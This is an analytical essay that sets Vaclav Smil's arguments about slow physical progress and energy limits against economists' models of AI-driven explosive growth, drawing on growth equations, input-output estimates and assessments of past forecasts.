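# Vaclav Smil's energy and materials objections to AI hype and explosive-growth forecasts

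## Smil's position and the growth forecasts it opposes

Vaclav Smil is a Czech-born Canadian historian of energy and technology who argues that the public expects far too much of new inventions, including artificial intelligence (AI). He says that energy, food, materials and transport improve slowly whatever happens in computing. Some economists and AI researchers, by contrast, argue that AI able to replace human workers could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now.

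Smil left Czechoslovakia in 1969, took a doctorate in Pennsylvania and moved to Winnipeg in 1972 to teach at the University of Manitoba, according to a critical profile in The Walrus. New Left Review describes how his work on energy history compares energy systems from prehistory to the present in common units such as watts per square metre. *Growth* (2019), his fortieth book, traces the rapid growth of embryos, skyscrapers, empires and economies and what follows it, which is sometimes collapse. *How the World Really Works* (2022) argues that the world could drop fossil fuels by 2050 only through an unthinkable economic retreat. *Invention and Innovation* (2023) covers three kinds of failed invention, according to a 2022 review in Publishers Weekly: those that spread and proved harmful, those that seemed set to dominate and then vanished, and those that still have not arrived.

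### Three premises

Smil's objection to AI hype comes down to three claims, scattered over these books and a number of essays.

The first objection is that hyped inventions usually disappoint. Smil (2023) holds that nobody can judge early on whether an invention will succeed, and that some problems are so hard that decades of money and effort do not guarantee a solution. The book includes AI as another field where the press announced a revolution, in this case in medical diagnosis, that did not arrive on schedule. Smil says he does not oppose the determined pursuit of inventions, but wants a better balance between seeking breakthroughs and spreading what already works. The poor record of past announcements is a good reason to be more skeptical of any new one, but it does not show which ones will fail.

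Smil argues that fast progress in computing does not carry over to the physical economy. The number of components on a microchip has doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's Law, and Smil thinks this has warped expectations about everything else. In his 2015 IEEE Spectrum column *Moore's Curse*, he calculated that performance in energy, materials and transport mostly improves by 1.5 to 3% a year, roughly a tenth as fast as chips. In his 2024 essay *Innovation with grains of salt*, he calls computing the most important exception to a general lack of acceleration. He writes that "the world of 2024 is just a version of the world of 1974": steam turbines still make most electricity, and blast furnaces still make primary steel.

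The third premise is that energy and materials limit how fast anything can grow. Smil makes two claims here, one about how large things can grow and one about how fast. On size, he told the Guardian in 2019 that "growth must come to an end", in an interview that UM Today's *Growth must end. Our economist friends don't seem to realise that* (2019) relayed to his old university. As a young professor he had rebuilt the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that forecast collapse on a finite planet, and judged it "utter nonsense". The Walrus points out that *Growth* reaches a conclusion close to that report's. On speed, the 2024 essay gives the example of green hydrogen, which producers make by splitting water with clean electricity. The world makes about 0.4 million tonnes a year, and cleaning up steel and ammonia alone would take nearly 150 million by 2050. Only the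 claim about speed bears directly on a growth forecast, since an economy can grow very fast before it reaches a limit on its size.

The opponents Smil names are Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects machine intelligence to overtake and merge with human intelligence by 2045; Yuval Noah Harari, the historian; Azeem Azhar, an investor who has announced an age in which energy and food become trivially cheap; and Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who wrote that AI will save the world. Andreessen has gone further than any economist discussed below. Fortune (2023) reports his estimate that American growth could reach 100% a year with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost.

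Kurzweil, Harari, Azhar and Andreessen are not growth economists. Smil has chided "our economist friends" in general, but it was the economics writer James Pethokoukis, in *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?*, who set Smil's figures beside the idea that AGI might bring growth of 30% a year. The economists themselves make a conditional claim, that growth could speed up enormously if AI becomes able to do nearly all work. Smil could be right about all four men without refuting that claim.

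### What explosive growth means, and how it could happen

Explosive growth means that gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, grows by more than 30% a year. Since 1900 it has grown about 3% a year. At 3% the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in 2.6. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), illustrates the difference with electrification. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, and at ten times the pace they would have needed seven years.

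Machines alone do not produce such growth today, and Davidson explains why with laptops. Hand a billion good ones to the workers who would gain most from them, and output rises. The next billion help less. By the time there are ten billion, another billion make almost no difference, because nobody is left to use them. A standard way to write this down is

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much capital counts. In words, output equals technology times capital and labour, and adding more of either one while the other stands still brings less and less. With a at one-third and a fixed workforce, ten times the capital yields only about 2.2 times the output. Wear, meanwhile, grows in step with the number of machines. Eventually replacing the worn ones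 uses up everything society sets aside for investment, and piling up capital stops producing growth.

Suppose now that AI and robots can do the work. Labour becomes what growth economists call an accumulable input, one whose supply rises when output rises. Land is not accumulable, and neither are workers in a modern economy, since richer countries do not have more children. Robots are. Society can spend part of this year's output on more "workers", who add to next year's output, part of which pays for more workers again. The two inputs merge into one and the equation shrinks to Y = A·K. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory, give A a plain meaning in this case: how many machines a machine can build per year. Diminishing returns have gone, and growth follows from

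growth = s·(Y/K) − d

where s is the share of output that society reinvests, Y/K is what a unit of capital produces in a year, and d is the share of capital that wears out.

Two illustrative cases show how strongly growth depends on the share of output reinvested and the output each unit of capital produces. If society reinvests 25% of output, each unit of capital produces a third of its value in a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually, growth is 8.3% minus 5%, or about 3% a year, roughly the world's current rate. If society instead reinvests 80% and each unit of capital produces half its value a year, with the same wear, growth is 40% minus 5%, or 35%.

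Full automation does not deliver explosive growth by itself. In the first case, it only keeps growth from petering out. Even an economy that reinvested everything it made would grow by only 28% a year if capital still produced a third of its value in output each year. Explosive growth also requires output per unit of capital to rise. It might, because an AI system that costs less than the yearly wage of the person it replaces earns back its price within a year. But the ratio is an average over all capital, including steel mills, power lines and mines.

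Smil's premises can be restated in these terms, although neither side does so. His figures of 1.5 to 3% are the rates at which machines such as turbines and furnaces improve. The formula depends on capacity growth, the rate at which the number of machines rises, and holds even if no machine improves, so his second premise does not directly challenge it. His third premise does, because it amounts to the claim that Y/K would stay low, or would fall once rapid building ran into scarce energy and materials.

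### Research as a second feedback

So far, these equations have held technology, A, constant. But a richer economy can also pay for more research, and if AI systems do the research, it can use its output to buy more researchers directly. Unlike a machine, one design can be used in any number of factories at once. If the number of factories and workers doubles, output doubles, and if the designs also improve, output more than doubles.

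Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the full report behind the summary, that this loop used to run through people. Better ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas, and the world economy's doubling time fell from perhaps 3,000 years ten millennia ago to a few decades. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. This broke the loop and growth settled at a steady pace, but AI workers would restore it.

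The historical half of this argument is weaker. Estimates of output thousands of years ago are very rough, and most papers on long-run growth favour a single jump around the Industrial Revolution over a smooth acceleration. Davidson's best support comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were isolated from one another 10,000 years ago. Kremer found that by 1500 their levels of technology ranked in exactly the order of their starting populations, though five regions is a small sample.

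### Davidson's odds

Davidson gave explosive growth by 2100 at least a 10% chance. He got this figure by multiplying a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. His central estimate was about 25% in the summary and about 30% in the full report, and he called it unstable. Explosive growth would require AI to replace workers in most jobs, including frontier science, founding companies, and running and upgrading factories.

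Davidson considered slow growth more likely than explosive growth. He gave a probability of at least 25%, with a central estimate of about 40%, that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only every 50 years or so, or growing about 1.4% a year. Steady progress since 1900 has required ever more researchers, and as population growth slows, their supply will run short unless AI fills the gap.

These odds date from June 2021, before ChatGPT, and the estimate for capable AI is now more out of date than the others. By September 2025, when Trammell and Korinek last revised their working paper, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2033. Someone who now put the chance of sufficiently capable AI this century at 90%, and kept Davidson's one-in-three chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth, would put the overall chance of explosive growth at 30%.

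Smil's objections bear on the one-in-three figure. Davidson lists the extraction and transport of raw materials among the bottlenecks that might hold growth back, along with slow experiments and regulation, and calls bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to his case. He counters that removing any obstacle would bring huge rewards, that large economies have grown 10% a year while catching up with richer ones, and that biological populations can grow faster than 30% a year. He thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question, so this is the least well-supported number in the report.

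### Which assumptions matter

Trammell and Korinek work through the models and record how each assumption affects growth, but they assign no probabilities. They published a version of the survey in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

Their firmest result is that automating production is enough to increase growth sharply. Machines must substitute for workers closely enough that capital can keep accumulating without running short of labour, even if they can't match people at everything. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is now at or below one and would have to rise above it. Growth would then increase sharply under almost any standard assumptions, unless society saves next to nothing or machines are very slow to reproduce themselves. If technology also keeps improving, the growth rate itself rises, so that, for example, the number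 of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next.

Automating research but not production would raise growth less, because ideas get harder to find. Using an economy-wide estimate of the return to research, and assuming population grows 1% a year, Trammell and Korinek find that it would raise the long-run growth of technology from about a third of a percent to half a percent a year, after a temporary burst. But the return to research varies widely between industries, and they put it at about fifteen times the economy-wide figure in semiconductors. If research needed only chips, automating it could easily set off explosive growth. The high return in semiconductors fits Smil's own view that computing is an outlier, but it leaves open how much of the economy can grow through progress in computing.

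Other assumptions keep growth down even when AI does the research. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Firms may also stop paying for innovations if a rival's improvement will make each one worthless within months. A few essential tasks that only people can do would hold back everything that depends on them.

Trammell and Korinek treat natural resources separately as a "fixed factor", an input such as land whose supply no investment can raise. If production requires such an input and nothing can replace it, growth eventually stops, with or without AI. They doubt that this will limit growth in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals are widespread at low concentrations and can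 be mined and refined with enough energy.

They therefore concentrate on a milder case in which land's share of income stays at 5%. Automating production raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. If technology improves by 1% a year, steady growth rises from 1.5% to 20%. Land prevents growth from accelerating further in this case, but not if research is automated too.

The 5% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from an economy growing at 3% a year. Trammell and Korinek note that studies often find energy very hard to replace with other inputs over short periods but easier over long ones. In an economy that doubles every 2.6 years, the short-term difficulty matters most. If energy use rose in step with output at 30% a year, the five-thousandfold margin of sunlight would last about 32 years.

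Trammell and Korinek accept that scarce resources could become the bottleneck in the end. Output would then grow only as fast as people or machines found ways to get more out of the same resources, and under pessimistic assumptions about research, growth would eventually slow. But they expect that automating both production and research in the near future would first bring a substantial period of accelerating growth.

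## Smil's historical evidence: failed inventions and slow progress outside computing

Smil backs his case with two kinds of historical evidence. *Invention and Innovation* describes nine inventions that disappointed, and in his essays he measures how slowly machines, crops and materials have improved over the past century. The disappointing inventions are weak evidence about AI, and some of what he wrote about AI now looks wrong. The measurements are stronger evidence, though the results depend heavily on what he chose to measure.

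### Nine disappointing inventions

Leaded gasoline, the insecticide DDT and chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerants spread widely and then proved harmful. Airships, supersonic airliners and nuclear fission seemed set to dominate but never did. The world is still waiting for vacuum-tube trains, cereal crops that supply their own nitrogen, and nuclear fusion.

Small doses of a lead compound were added to gasoline to stop early car engines from "knocking", which happened when some of the fuel ignited spontaneously and damaged the engine. People had known since antiquity that lead is poisonous, and ethanol would also have worked. *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, Rao's review of the book, retells Smil's explanation that General Motors pushed lead because it could not have controlled an ethanol business. The United States began phasing lead out in the 1970s, mainly because of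 smog.

Airships looked like serious rivals to aeroplanes until the mid-1930s. Travelling from London to Singapore by aeroplane could take eight days and 22 stops, while the Graf Zeppelin covered 1.7 million kilometres without injuring anyone, according to American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a hostile review of Smil's book. Then the Hindenburg burned in front of newsreel cameras in 1937. Better engines were already giving aeroplanes more range and capacity, and even the reviewer thinks aeroplanes would eventually have beaten airships.

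Fusion research received about $200 billion between 1950 and 2020, by Smil's count, without producing a commercial power station. In an interview with the Swiss bank Pictet, *Vaclav Smil on overhyped inventions, category errors and missed opportunities*, he complains that the press once again announced that fusion was close after some experimental progress in 2022. He first heard a talk about small modular fission reactors in 1982 and is still waiting for them.

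Smil cites airships and supersonic airliners as evidence that nobody can tell early which inventions will succeed, and fusion as his main evidence that money and persistence may not be enough. He also argues that every major advance brings its own harms, which may be obvious from the start, as with lead, or emerge decades later, as with CFCs. He adds that the quickest way to market may be the wrong one. The nuclear industry, for example, got started quickly by adapting a submarine reactor for use on land, which was convenient but not the best design available.

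These warnings are sensible, but Smil's nine inventions can't show how often inventions disappoint, because he picked them all for having disappointed. Measuring that would require a list made before the results were known. The nearest thing to one is on the cover of his own book, an 1829 cartoon by William Heath that mocks inventors' fantasies, including a vacuum tube running straight to Bengal. American Affairs points out that nearly everything else Heath mocked existed within a century, including the railway, the aeroplane, the automobile and the airship. The cartoon isn't a random sample either, since Heath presumably drew ideas that people were already discussing, but a reader in 1829 who dismissed all of them would have been wrong about most. The airship is a success on this list and a failure in Smil's book, so any failure rate would also depend on how much an invention has to achieve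 to count as a success.

The three harmful inventions support a growth forecast, because a technology can do serious damage and still raise output quickly. Leaded gasoline, DDT and CFCs did what their makers promised and spread around the world. American Affairs credits DDT with saving an estimated 500 million lives.

That leaves six cases, and the reviewer disputes Smil's explanation of some of them. Smil emphasizes engineering and cost, while the reviewer blames public alarm and cautious regulators for much of what happened to fission and supersonic flight. The reviewer also argues that if progress is naturally as slow as Smil believes, obstruction is a bigger danger than hype. This is a fair criticism of the book, but it does little to support forecasts of explosive growth, because AI that ran factories and power stations would also need permits.

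### What Smil wrote about AI

In the book, Smil includes AI in a list of promises that the press repeated uncritically. Because computers had beaten the best human players at chess and Go, IBM's Watson was expected to replace radiologists soon, but in January 2022 IBM announced that it was selling Watson and leaving health care. Forecasters had also promised completely self-driving cars everywhere by 2020, and Smil observed that there were none in 2022. Colonists were supposed to leave for Mars in 2022, and electric vehicles were supposed to replace every combustion engine on the road by 2025. In 2022, electric vehicles made up less than 2% of the world's 1.4 billion motor vehicles.

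One item in this list rests on systematic evidence, a study of nearly 4,000 news stories about brain-computer interfaces from 2010 to 2017, which found that a quarter made extreme and highly improbable claims. This is good evidence that journalists exaggerate, but it doesn't show how the technology itself turned out, and the press is easier to criticize than the people who build technologies or forecast them for a living.

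Smil addressed AI more directly in his 2024 essay for Pictet, where he asked readers to list what would really "save the world" and consider what AI would do about each item in five or ten years. His own list included the elimination of nuclear weapons, the economic development of Africa and the end of malnutrition. He did not expect large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to transform society, crime or politics, and wondered whether their contribution would be "writing personalised rejection letters". The five-year period ends in 2029, so it is too early to answer his question.

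### How those remarks look in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary commercial service in parts of the United States. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 American cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). State regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show that it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. The same data show that nearly 48% of the miles Waymo drove in the state that quarter had no rider aboard, and that its remote staff had to help a car about four times per 100 rides. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter on revenue of $372 million.

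Smil was right about the 2020 date for self-driving cars, and they are still far from widespread. But a reader of his list could easily have concluded that the technology wasn't coming, when it turned out to be late.

His remark about radiologists has held up better. AI can read some scans well. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a model tested in an international study that, given one scan with cancer and one without, rated the one with cancer as more suspicious roughly 89% of the time. Accuracy hasn't made radiologists redundant, though. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow the work down, because someone has to check which of the findings are real. Smil had made a similar point about electronic health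 records, which 74% of the physicians in a 2018 survey said had increased their workload. A market-data firm's study, covered in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), found that hospitals are short of radiologists and are buying AI to get through more scans, not to replace the people who read them. It also found that reimbursement determines which tools spread.

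Skeptics badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives this as the most striking example in a broader scoring of AI forecasts against what happened over the previous 18 months.

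Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, missed by the most. AI experts came closer but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed that by July.

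The heads of AI companies, the group Smil would trust least, did well and were only a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd has argued for fast AI progress and chose which forecasts to score, and 18 months is a short period to judge by. But many of the forecasts were formal, with numbers and dates, and they include Todd's own misses. For this technology, over this period, discounting the hype as heavily as Smil recommends would have made a forecaster less accurate.

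This refutes Smil's argument about the rejection letters, but not everything he said about language models. Proving theorems is work with information, which he had always treated as the exception.

### Growth has not followed yet

Most of the forecasters Todd scored did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had them. Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or roughly 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. The economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that this build-out has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to compare the economy's actual path with one in which this spending had stayed on its earlier trend. The extra spending came to 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of it went on imports, which don't add to American output. Including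 the effect of the stock-market boom raises the estimated gain to about 0.6%.

These estimates measure what *building* data centres does for the economy and exclude the benefits of using AI. Because imported chips count towards output in the countries that make them, the effect on gross world product should be larger relative to the spending than the American figure suggests. AI's own contribution would appear in productivity, where Furman sees signs of a gain that are "debatable and not large".

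Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, also judge that AI has had little effect on productivity growth so far, and they trace the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI. Output per hour grew about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that grew just 0.07% after excluding the effects of adding workers and equipment and using them more intensively. This measure is about the closest official statistic to A, the level of technology in the growth equations. A single year of it is noisy, so the figure is stronger evidence against a boom than for stagnation.

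Both Smil and the growth forecasters would expect all this. The forecasters' claim is about an economy in which AI does nearly all the work, but Carollo and colleagues find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The lack of a boom therefore does little to settle who is right.

### Moore's Curse

The more serious historical argument rests on the individual rates in Smil's IEEE Spectrum column *Moore's Curse*. The table adds a battery figure from his 2023 Wall Street Journal essay.

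| What improved | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| US corn yield | since 1950 | +2% |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 1900–2000 | +1.5% |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | +2.6% |
| Miles per gallon, new US cars | 1973–2014 | +2.5% |
| Energy used per tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | +5.6% |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | since 1958 | about zero |
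| Battery energy per kilogram | 1900–2022 | +2% |

Over 60 years, steelmakers cut the energy needed to make a tonne of steel from about 50 gigajoules to less than 20. Ocean liners travelled at 35 kilometres an hour in 1900, and the Boeing 707 flew at 885 in 1958. The Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707. The number of components on a microchip, meanwhile, grew by 35 to 46% a year, depending on the version of Moore's Law.

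Corn, steel and turbines are better evidence than the nine inventions, because Smil had reason to choose them for their enormous importance, regardless of how they turned out. He is plainly right that they improved far more slowly than chips.

The implications for an economy run by AI are less clear. Several of these measures have physical ceilings. A turbine can't turn more than 100% of its heat into electricity, and drag rises steeply as an airliner nears the speed of sound. The number of components on a chip in 1971 was far from any comparable ceiling, so the comparison partly reflects how much room each technology had to improve. The rates also depended on how many human engineers companies and governments were willing to pay for, and on what those engineers achieved. If AI multiplied the research effort many times over, past rates would be a poor guide for anything still far from its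 ceiling, though more research might change jet speed very little.

### Energy per kilogram, or price

The battery case shows how much depends on the measure. The best battery of 1900 stored 25 watt-hours per kilogram, and the best lithium-ion batteries in large-scale commercial use in 2022 stored 12 times as much, about 300. Spread over 122 years, that is

12^(1/122) ≈ 1.02

or about 2% a year. *Tech Progress Is Slowing Down*, the Wall Street Journal essay, which *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?* quotes at length, presents this as a case where exponential growth has not happened. Strictly speaking, steady growth of 2% a year *is* exponential. It just doubles every 34 years. The figures support the claim that batteries improved slowly, which is all Smil needs.

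Long averages can also hide when the improvement came. If Smil had averaged the growth in travel speed over the whole period from 1900 to 2014, he would have got a little under 3% a year, which matches neither the six decades of rapid gains nor the standstill that followed.

Smil's column puts typical declines in cost, like typical gains in performance, at 1.5 to 3% a year, but solar power has become cheaper much faster. Its price fell by 99% in almost 40 years, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, or about 11% a year. At 3% a year, the price would have fallen by only about 70% in 40 years, to roughly 30 times the actual level. Lithium-ion batteries have also become cheaper much faster than they have become lighter.

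The right measure of battery progress depends on the question. Long-haul jets still burn kerosene because batteries store too little energy per kilogram. For a battery beside a solar farm, weight hardly matters and price is more important. Growth forecasts are mostly about how much a given sum will buy, so price is usually the more relevant measure for them, and Smil's battery figure understates how much has changed.

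Smil's two essays don't quite agree about solar. *Moore's Curse* counts photovoltaic cells, along with light-emitting diodes, among the products that the electronics revolution made cheaper and more powerful. The later essay lists solar cells among fields where people wrongly expect gains like those in chips. Solar's price record fits the earlier essay better. It also weakens his claim that progress in computing doesn't carry over to other fields, at least for energy devices made of semiconductors.

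But solar is only one technology, and its panels are made from semiconductors, unlike steel or corn. A cheap panel still needs land, installation and a grid connection. And 11% a year is slow compared with AI, where one OpenAI executive says prices fell by 99% in 18 months.

### Is Smil just a pessimist?

In *The Paradoxical Malthusian* (2020), Pierre Desrochers, a geographer at the University of Toronto, places Smil in the tradition of Thomas Malthus, who argued that population would outrun the food supply. The paradox is that Smil's own histories are full of people overcoming scarcity. Farmers have raised yields enormously, for instance, but Smil treats this mainly as a drain on finite resources. Desrochers argues that Smil neglects how prices and competition give people a reason to find more of a scarce resource, use less of it or switch to something else. Past rates of improvement don't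 show how hard people would work to overcome a shortage that was holding back an economy growing at 30% a year.

This is a good objection to treating Smil's rates as fixed, though Desrochers admits that the essay is as one-sided as its target. It is less convincing as a portrait of Smil. By Desrochers's own account, Smil has dismissed biofuels and the hydrogen economy, which optimists favoured, and also "peak oil", the pessimists' forecast that world oil production would soon start to decline permanently. As a young professor he was just as rude about *The Limits to Growth*. When Pictet raised his reputation for pessimism, he objected to people labelling facts as pessimistic and said that the best grounds for optimism were the huge opportunities to cut waste. Cities often lose 30 to 40% of their drinking water through leaks and bad plumbing, and farmers often lose 50 to 70% of the nitrogen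 they apply as fertiliser, problems that could be fixed without new inventions.

His record is hard to assess, however, because, as Desrochers notes, he has avoided detailed predictions throughout his career. Todd could work out who had been wrong about AI, and by how much, because the forecasters gave numbers and dates. Smil usually judges other people's forecasts, and a critic who says that a breakthrough won't arrive on schedule will be right most of the time, even about some breakthroughs that arrive a few years late.

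## Whether energy and materials would hold back an automated economy

In *Growth*, Smil gives a principled reason for avoiding dated forecasts. Almost everything that grows, from bacteria and piglets to empires, follows an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off, but it is very hard to predict where the curve will bend. The economist Diane Coyle identifies this as the book's common thread in her review, *Growth and civilisation*.

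The standard S-shape is the logistic curve:

growth rate = r·(1 − N/C)

where N is the present size, C is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate while N is still tiny compared with C. Take two quantities that both start out growing at almost 30% a year, one with a ceiling 100 times its starting size and the other with a ceiling 1,000 times. After each has grown tenfold, the one with the low ceiling is growing at 27% a year and the other at 29.7%. Real economies fluctuate by more than that from one year to the next, so early data can't reveal the ceiling.

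Growth can resume even after an apparent peak. A critical review of the book in The New Atlantis points out that the apparent peak in world oil production in the 1970s was the top of one S-curve and the bottom of another, which began when drillers learned to get oil out of shale.

Forecasters can't treat a long run of growth as evidence that no ceiling exists, and Smil can't say how near it is. According to The New Atlantis, he makes no strong claim about where the limits lie, though he thinks societies will have to restrain growth by the end of this century. He also claims that the supply of energy sets how fast anything can grow, which is a more direct challenge to explosive growth than a distant ceiling.

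### How far away the ceilings are

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assess nine objections to explosive growth, including physical limits. They estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use. People have built on 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. That leaves room for a 67-fold expansion, which Erdil and Besiroglu round up to 100.

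They mistakenly put human energy use at 40 trillion watts, about twice the 18 trillion in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that people use 0.01% of incoming sunlight, which implies that energy use could grow 10,000-fold.

These discrepancies matter little because, at 30% growth a year, a factor of two changes the timeline by only 2.6 years. A 100-fold rise takes about 18 years and a 67-fold rise takes 16. Binder's posts also imply a more practical limit than total sunlight. Solar panels over all the world's land would deliver about 330 times present energy use, enough for 22 years of growth at 30% even if each unit of output needed as much energy as it does now. Covering all the land is unrealistic, but covering a tenth of it would still allow about 13 years. Energy limits this distant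 therefore leave plenty of room for a burst of explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that land, energy or capital would block explosive growth, and "very unlikely" that fundamental physics would. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era and has met one serious bottleneck, when population stopped rising with wealth. They apply a statistical rule for rare events to this record and get a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. They then lower that figure substantially, largely because labour and capital together still show strong returns. One past bottleneck is very little evidence for either a high or a low estimate.

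Sunlight and land are also the most generous limits they could have chosen, and copper would constrain growth much sooner. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines means mining about as much again as people have mined in all of history. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, average ore grades have already fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5%. In an economy ten times the present size, which growth of 30% a year would produce in about nine years, miners would be digging ore of about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times the energy.

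Aluminium can replace copper in cables. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. Binder also calculates that if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment per tonne, the economy's maximum growth rate would fall by only about 2%, because mining these metals is a small part of production.

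Oil is a harder constraint. Building the capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil, and there isn't enough to build one five times the size. At 30% annual growth, the economy would quadruple in just over five years. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy growing this fast would therefore have to switch to electricity within the first few years.

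### Building more machines without improving them

Smil's rates in *Moore's Curse* measure how fast machines improve, but the number of machines can grow much faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Rose Hadshar, notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years. However, those industries could get steel, electricity and workers from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

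In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar ask how quickly physical capital can reproduce itself. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note mistakenly prints "bn"). If all that value took the form of new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar cut this to a year or less, arguing that automated factories could run all night and that AI managers might make them two to four times as productive.

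The two-year figure is a useful check but probably too short. Manufacturing value excludes what factories buy, such as ore and electricity, so the $5.4 trillion leaves out the mines and power stations that supply them, which would also have to double. Shortening the figure to one year also relies on a guess about how much better AI would run a factory.

### Binder's input-output estimate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data that include the mines and power stations. Every five years the US Census Bureau surveys what businesses buy and from whom, and government statisticians turn the answers into input-output tables. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries and list, for example, the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of smelted aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and structures each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief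 developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

Each industry's output has to cover the materials other industries use up, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment for expansion. Binder looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together, assuming that robots and AI do the work and nobody consumes anything. In effect, this replaces the basic growth model's single ratio of output to capital with a separate ratio for each industry.

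An automated economy growing at top speed would double its physical output about every year. The US economy today grows far more slowly, mainly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces what has worn out. The faster economy would also make different things. In Binder's first post, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%.

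*The AI Industrial Explosion* also gives growth rates under less favourable assumptions. The table converts some of them to annual percentages. All the rates assume that plants run day and night, with breaks for maintenance, and that automation is the only change in technology. The first four rows are cumulative.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything reinvested, robots and chips paid for | 120% | 0.9 years |
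| Mining and fossil fuels also need twice the capital | 101% | 1.0 years |
| New buildings and equipment also arrive late | 80% | 1.2 years |
| People also consume part of the output | 38% | 2.2 years |
| Everything reinvested, power from solar and batteries at 2030 costs | 57% | 1.5 years |
| The same at 2023 costs | 45% | 1.9 years |

Growth exceeds the 30% threshold in every row, but no row combines a solar-powered economy with delays and consumption. The doubled mining and fuel costs are meant to account for replacing fossil fuels, but they slow growth much less than the switch to solar power does. If delays and consumption reduced the solar growth rate at 2030 costs by the same proportion as the fossil-fuel growth rate, growth would be about 23% a year. This rough estimate suggests that an economy using current production methods and no fossil fuels could fall short of explosive growth,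 though it would still grow more than seven times as fast as the world economy does now.

Better methods could make up the difference. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that redesigning production around robots, with methods industry has already used somewhere, would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, without accounting for consumption.

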